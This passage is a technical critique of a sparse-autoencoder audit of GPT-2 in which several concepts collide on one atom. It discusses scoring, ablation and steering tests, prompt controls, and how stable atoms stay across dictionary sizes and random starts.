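A polysemantic atom also has a low F1 for each of its meanings. If it fires on all text about eight equally common subjects and on nothing else, its precision for law is 1/8 and its F1 is 0.22. Scoring it against all eight subjects together raises its F1 to 1. An atom that fires on 40 specialised subjects, including these eight, would have an F1 of 0.05 for law and only 0.33 for the eight together, because most of its firings fall on the other 32. The joint score therefore helps to distinguish several meanings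 from one broad meaning. It combines several concepts to match one atom, which is the reverse of the method in the paper on concept annotations.

Labels cover only the subjects someone thought of, so it also helps to read examples of text from the whole range of the atom's activations. The strongest examples may all belong to one meaning. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model 40 examples sampled this way for each atom and asked it for a label. They then tested how well the label predicted where the atom fires, using 100 sequences on which it was active and 100 on which it wasn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If an atom fired equally often on eight subjects and its label named only law, the label would score about 0.56.

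Examples of atom 17413 firing should be easy to find. For the first SAE in Bloom's set, Neuronpedia draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. The atom would fire about 14,000 times in a sample of that size.

### Ablation and steering on GPT-2

An atom's firing on a concept doesn't show that the atom affects how the model uses that concept. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages and found atoms that closely tracked properties of the input. One fired exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part to be complete. They set this atom to zero, to its largest value, and to the negative of that value in case its effect was the reverse of what they expected. In every example they report, the model still produced the same number of parts. An atom for adjectives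 had no visible effect either. These models had only two layers, so the failure may be less common in GPT-2.

Bal's software measures ablation and steering specificity in GPT-2 much as in the toy model. It puts the edited reconstruction back into GPT-2 at layer 8, runs the remaining layers, and compares the change in the scores of the concept's words with the average change for other concepts' words.

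Bal reports results for the seven concepts that reached a cosine of 0.5:

| Measure | Result | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that never fired | 1 of 7 | not given |
| Median ablation specificity | 1.63 | 0.05 to 5.34 |
| Median steering specificity | 2.23 | 0.69 to 3.54 |

One of the seven atoms was silent, but seven is too few to estimate closely how common silent atoms are. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 0.4 to 58 per cent.

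In the toy experiments, Bal computed intervals for medians by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the measured values and taking its median. If he did the same here, a 95 per cent interval for seven values runs from the second-lowest value to the second-highest. The silent atom has an ablation specificity of zero, so the interval's lower end, 0.05, belongs to an atom that did fire. Removing that atom lowered the scores of its concept's words by only a twentieth of the average change for other concepts' words. In the steering test, at least two of the seven atoms had a specificity of 0.69 or less.

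Even a specificity of 1.63 is weak evidence for a single concept. If an atom had nothing to do with any of the concepts and its effects on their words were normally distributed around zero, about one concept in ten would still have a specificity of at least 1.63. A median that high across seven independent concepts would occur by chance only about once in 400 audits, so the seven matches as a group probably have some connection with their concepts.

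#### Why the colliding concepts need their own run

These seven are the closest matches in the audit, so they are a poor guide to matches at 0.30. They also leave out at least 15 of the 22 colliding concepts. Bal's estimate of the concept direction determines which atom he tests. He argues that firing, ablation and steering don't depend on this estimate, which is true only once he has chosen the atom.

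Specificity is also harder to interpret when several concepts share an atom, because the average over other concepts includes those that share it. Suppose an atom changes the scores for eight concepts, including law, by 1 each and those for the other 75 by 0.1. Its specificity for law is 5.7, but it would be 10 if law were the only concept whose score changed by 1. It would be better to report the change for each of the 83 concepts separately.

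Steering with atom 14149 adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about. If the atom has several meanings, steering with it in neutral prompts should make words from each of those subjects more likely, although later layers may favour the ones that suit the context. If it represents specialised writing, words from subjects that didn't match it should also become more likely. For a concept with a negative cosine, an increase in the probability of its words would show only that the direction is useful for steering, as in the toy model.

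If the prompts end in full stops, the next word starts a new sentence, so words like "court" are unlikely with or without the atom. Measuring the effect partway through a sentence about law would be a fairer test.

A weak result would also need comparison with results for ordinary atoms. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested whether four SAEs for GPT-2 small have separate sets of atoms for a city's country and its continent. It trained a filter to choose atoms that would change one fact without changing the other. The SAEs struggled to match the model's own neurons, and none came close to directions that another method had learned for the task. So a colliding atom with unspecific effects might be no worse than others in its dictionary.

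### Changing the prompts

Testing the effect of deleting each prompt's final full stop requires no new prompts. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the deletion leaves the activation vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged. Repeating the match with the vectors at the last word of each prompt therefore gives the same result as deleting the full stops. If atom 17413 were no longer the best match for its five concepts, this would support the idea that it matched the ends of sentences. But the last word also affects the activation vector, so averaging over several tokens in each prompt would be a better check.

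Another useful check is whether the last token belongs to the prompt. Programs often add filler tokens to make all prompts in a batch the same length, and if the filler comes at the end, the last position holds filler. *a peek inside the black box part 1* found atoms that specialised in one category of text in GPT-2 small, but only after masking the tokens properly. There is no sign that Bal's code has this problem.

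To test for style, someone could write about law in everyday language and about other subjects in a technical style. The combination of two results would separate the main possibilities for an atom that fires on Bal's law prompts:

| What the atom responds to | Law in everyday language | Immunology in technical language |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate subjects, including law | Fires | Silent |
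| Specialised subjects in general | Fires | Fires |
| A technical style | Silent | Fires |

Immunology could be one of the atom's meanings, so the test needs many new subjects. If the atom fired on everyday writing about law but on only three of 40 new subjects, it would be reasonable to call it polysemantic. If it fired on 35 of them, it would be far more likely to have one broad meaning. A result near the middle would be inconclusive, and there may be no sharp line between having several meanings and having one broad one.

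#### Matched pairs

Contrast prompts that differ from the concept prompts only in subject would remove most differences in style. For example, "The judge read the letter before lunch" could be paired with "The chef read the letter before lunch".

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses matched pairs of this kind, in which a bird image is edited to replace one attribute with another. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the edit switched the matched atoms on (+1), switched them off (−1) or made no difference (0). Their score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one. SAEs with random weights scored close to zero, but an existing measure, based on how similar an atom's inputs are, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random ones.

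The same score would work for sentences. An atom for full stops or formal writing should score about zero on the judge and chef sentences, since both have the same form. An atom for law and an atom for specialised subjects should both score well above zero, but the second atom's score should fall to about zero if a sentence about immunology replaces the chef sentence.

### Changing the dictionary

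The concept directions come from GPT-2, not from the SAE, so anyone could match the same 83 directions to a different dictionary. If the collision also appears in dictionaries with other sizes and random starts, it's unlikely to be an accident of Bal's dictionary. But if the directions share a style or a noisy axis, they will share it whichever dictionary is used, so finding the collision again wouldn't show that the atom represents the concepts.

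#### A wider dictionary

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) took the 80 atoms with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how much these sets overlapped. On every dataset, an SAE with about 65,000 atoms had less overlap than one with about 16,000 at a similar sparsity. Both had less overlap than the language model's own neurons. This suggests that more atoms reduce sharing, though some sharing remained. Overlap can come from broad atoms as well as polysemantic ones.

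If a wider dictionary has separate atoms for astronomy, cryptography and law, the collision will disappear. That alone wouldn't show whether atom 14149 was polysemantic or broad, because either kind of atom can split by subject.

The cosines between the new atoms would help show whether the old atom was a mixture of unrelated subjects or had one broad meaning. If it was an equal mixture of eight subjects, each new atom should have a cosine of about 0.35 with the old atom and about zero with the other new atoms. If it had one broad meaning that all the new atoms contain, the new atoms should resemble each other. For example, new atoms that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the old atom, and nothing else in common, would have cosines of 0.49 with each other.

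The 0.7 cutoff for novel atoms in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* could miss the first kind of split. If eight atoms together replace an old one but each has a similarity of only 0.35 to it, all eight would count as novel.

#### Another random start

If atom 14149 disappears when someone retrains the SAE from another random start, this may mean little, because many atoms do. Studies differ on how many:

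| Source | Dictionaries compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two TopK SAEs for Llama 3 8B, 131,000 atoms each | 30 per cent of atoms shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, 32,768 atoms each | 42 per cent of atoms shared |
| Earlier work cited by Paulo and Belrose | Smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 | Over 90 per cent of atoms shared |
| Song and colleagues | TopK SAEs for a language model | Mean cosine of about 0.80 |

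Paulo and Belrose count an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Song and colleagues average the decoder cosines over all pairs, so the two papers' figures measure different things. If 70 per cent of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the mean would be 0.80, even though 30 per cent of the atoms had no close partner.

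The two papers also seem to disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs in real models. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, with 16 features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But Song and colleagues set the number of active atoms to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. The results on real models are therefore the better guide for Bal's dictionary, a ReLU SAE for GPT-2. They suggest that most of its atoms would reappear if it were retrained. However, it may be larger than the dictionaries in the earlier work, and agreement fell as dictionaries grew.

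One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had an atom for words common in formal and legal language, and its label scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two atoms had a similarity of only 0.27. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because one atom had a good label and the other a poor one, so it isn't typical. But it shows that an SAE can lack a clear legal atom because of its random initialization, and that the best available substitute can be an atom for punctuation.

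Adding more random starts helps only slowly. Across nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of atoms still appeared in only one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that such atoms contribute little to reconstruction and mostly respond to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of text. As a group, however, they occupy much the same part of the space in each SAE. So if a concept's nearest atom disappears, a group of atoms in the new dictionary may still cover the same directions, which is worth checking.

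Finding a partner for atom 14149 isn't enough, because the partner may represent a different concept. Ghosh and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. Matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave the same partner for 85 per cent of atoms, but only 47 per cent also had cosines above 0.7. In a smaller run on 5 million tokens, an atom for medical words had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. The two atoms had an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

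Training a second SAE from a new random initialization could also help distinguish an atom with several meanings from one with a single broad meaning. If the first SAE merged eight unrelated subjects because doing so barely increased the training loss, the second would probably merge different ones. If the same eight subjects shared an atom again, they would probably have something in common in GPT-2 or in Bal's prompts.

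### What each view predicts for these tests

The table has the same columns as the one for the earlier tests but covers only concepts with positive cosines. "Fresh prompts" are new prompts written in the same way as the old ones.

| Test | Several meanings | Broad atom stands in | Consistent style | Sampling noise | Hubness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing on matched concepts | High | High | High | Varies | Usually low |
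| Firing on new specialised subjects | Low | High | High if the style is the same | Varies | Usually low |
| Words that steering raises | Those of each matched concept | Those of many specialised subjects | Those typical of the style | No link to the concepts | No link to the concepts |
| Everyday language | Still fires | Still fires | Stops firing | Varies | Usually low |
| Fresh prompts | Matches stay | Matches stay | Matches stay | Concepts and signs change | Atom stays popular, concepts may change |
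| Wider dictionary | Splits into unrelated atoms | Splits into similar atoms | Collision stays | Collision stays | Collision moves or disappears |
| New random start | Other subjects may merge | Similar atom returns | Similar atom returns | Similar atom returns | Another atom may become popular |

Noise and hubness were hard to separate using only the dictionary and the original prompts, but fresh prompts and a retrained SAE should affect them differently. If noise causes the collision, fresh prompts should change which concepts share an atom, as well as their signs, because they change the noise in each concept direction. Retraining the SAE leaves that noise unchanged, so the same concepts should collide again on whichever new atom lies closest to the noisy axis. If the collision instead depends on hubness, where one atom in Bal's dictionary has a slight advantage, retraining should break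 it up or move it to different concepts.
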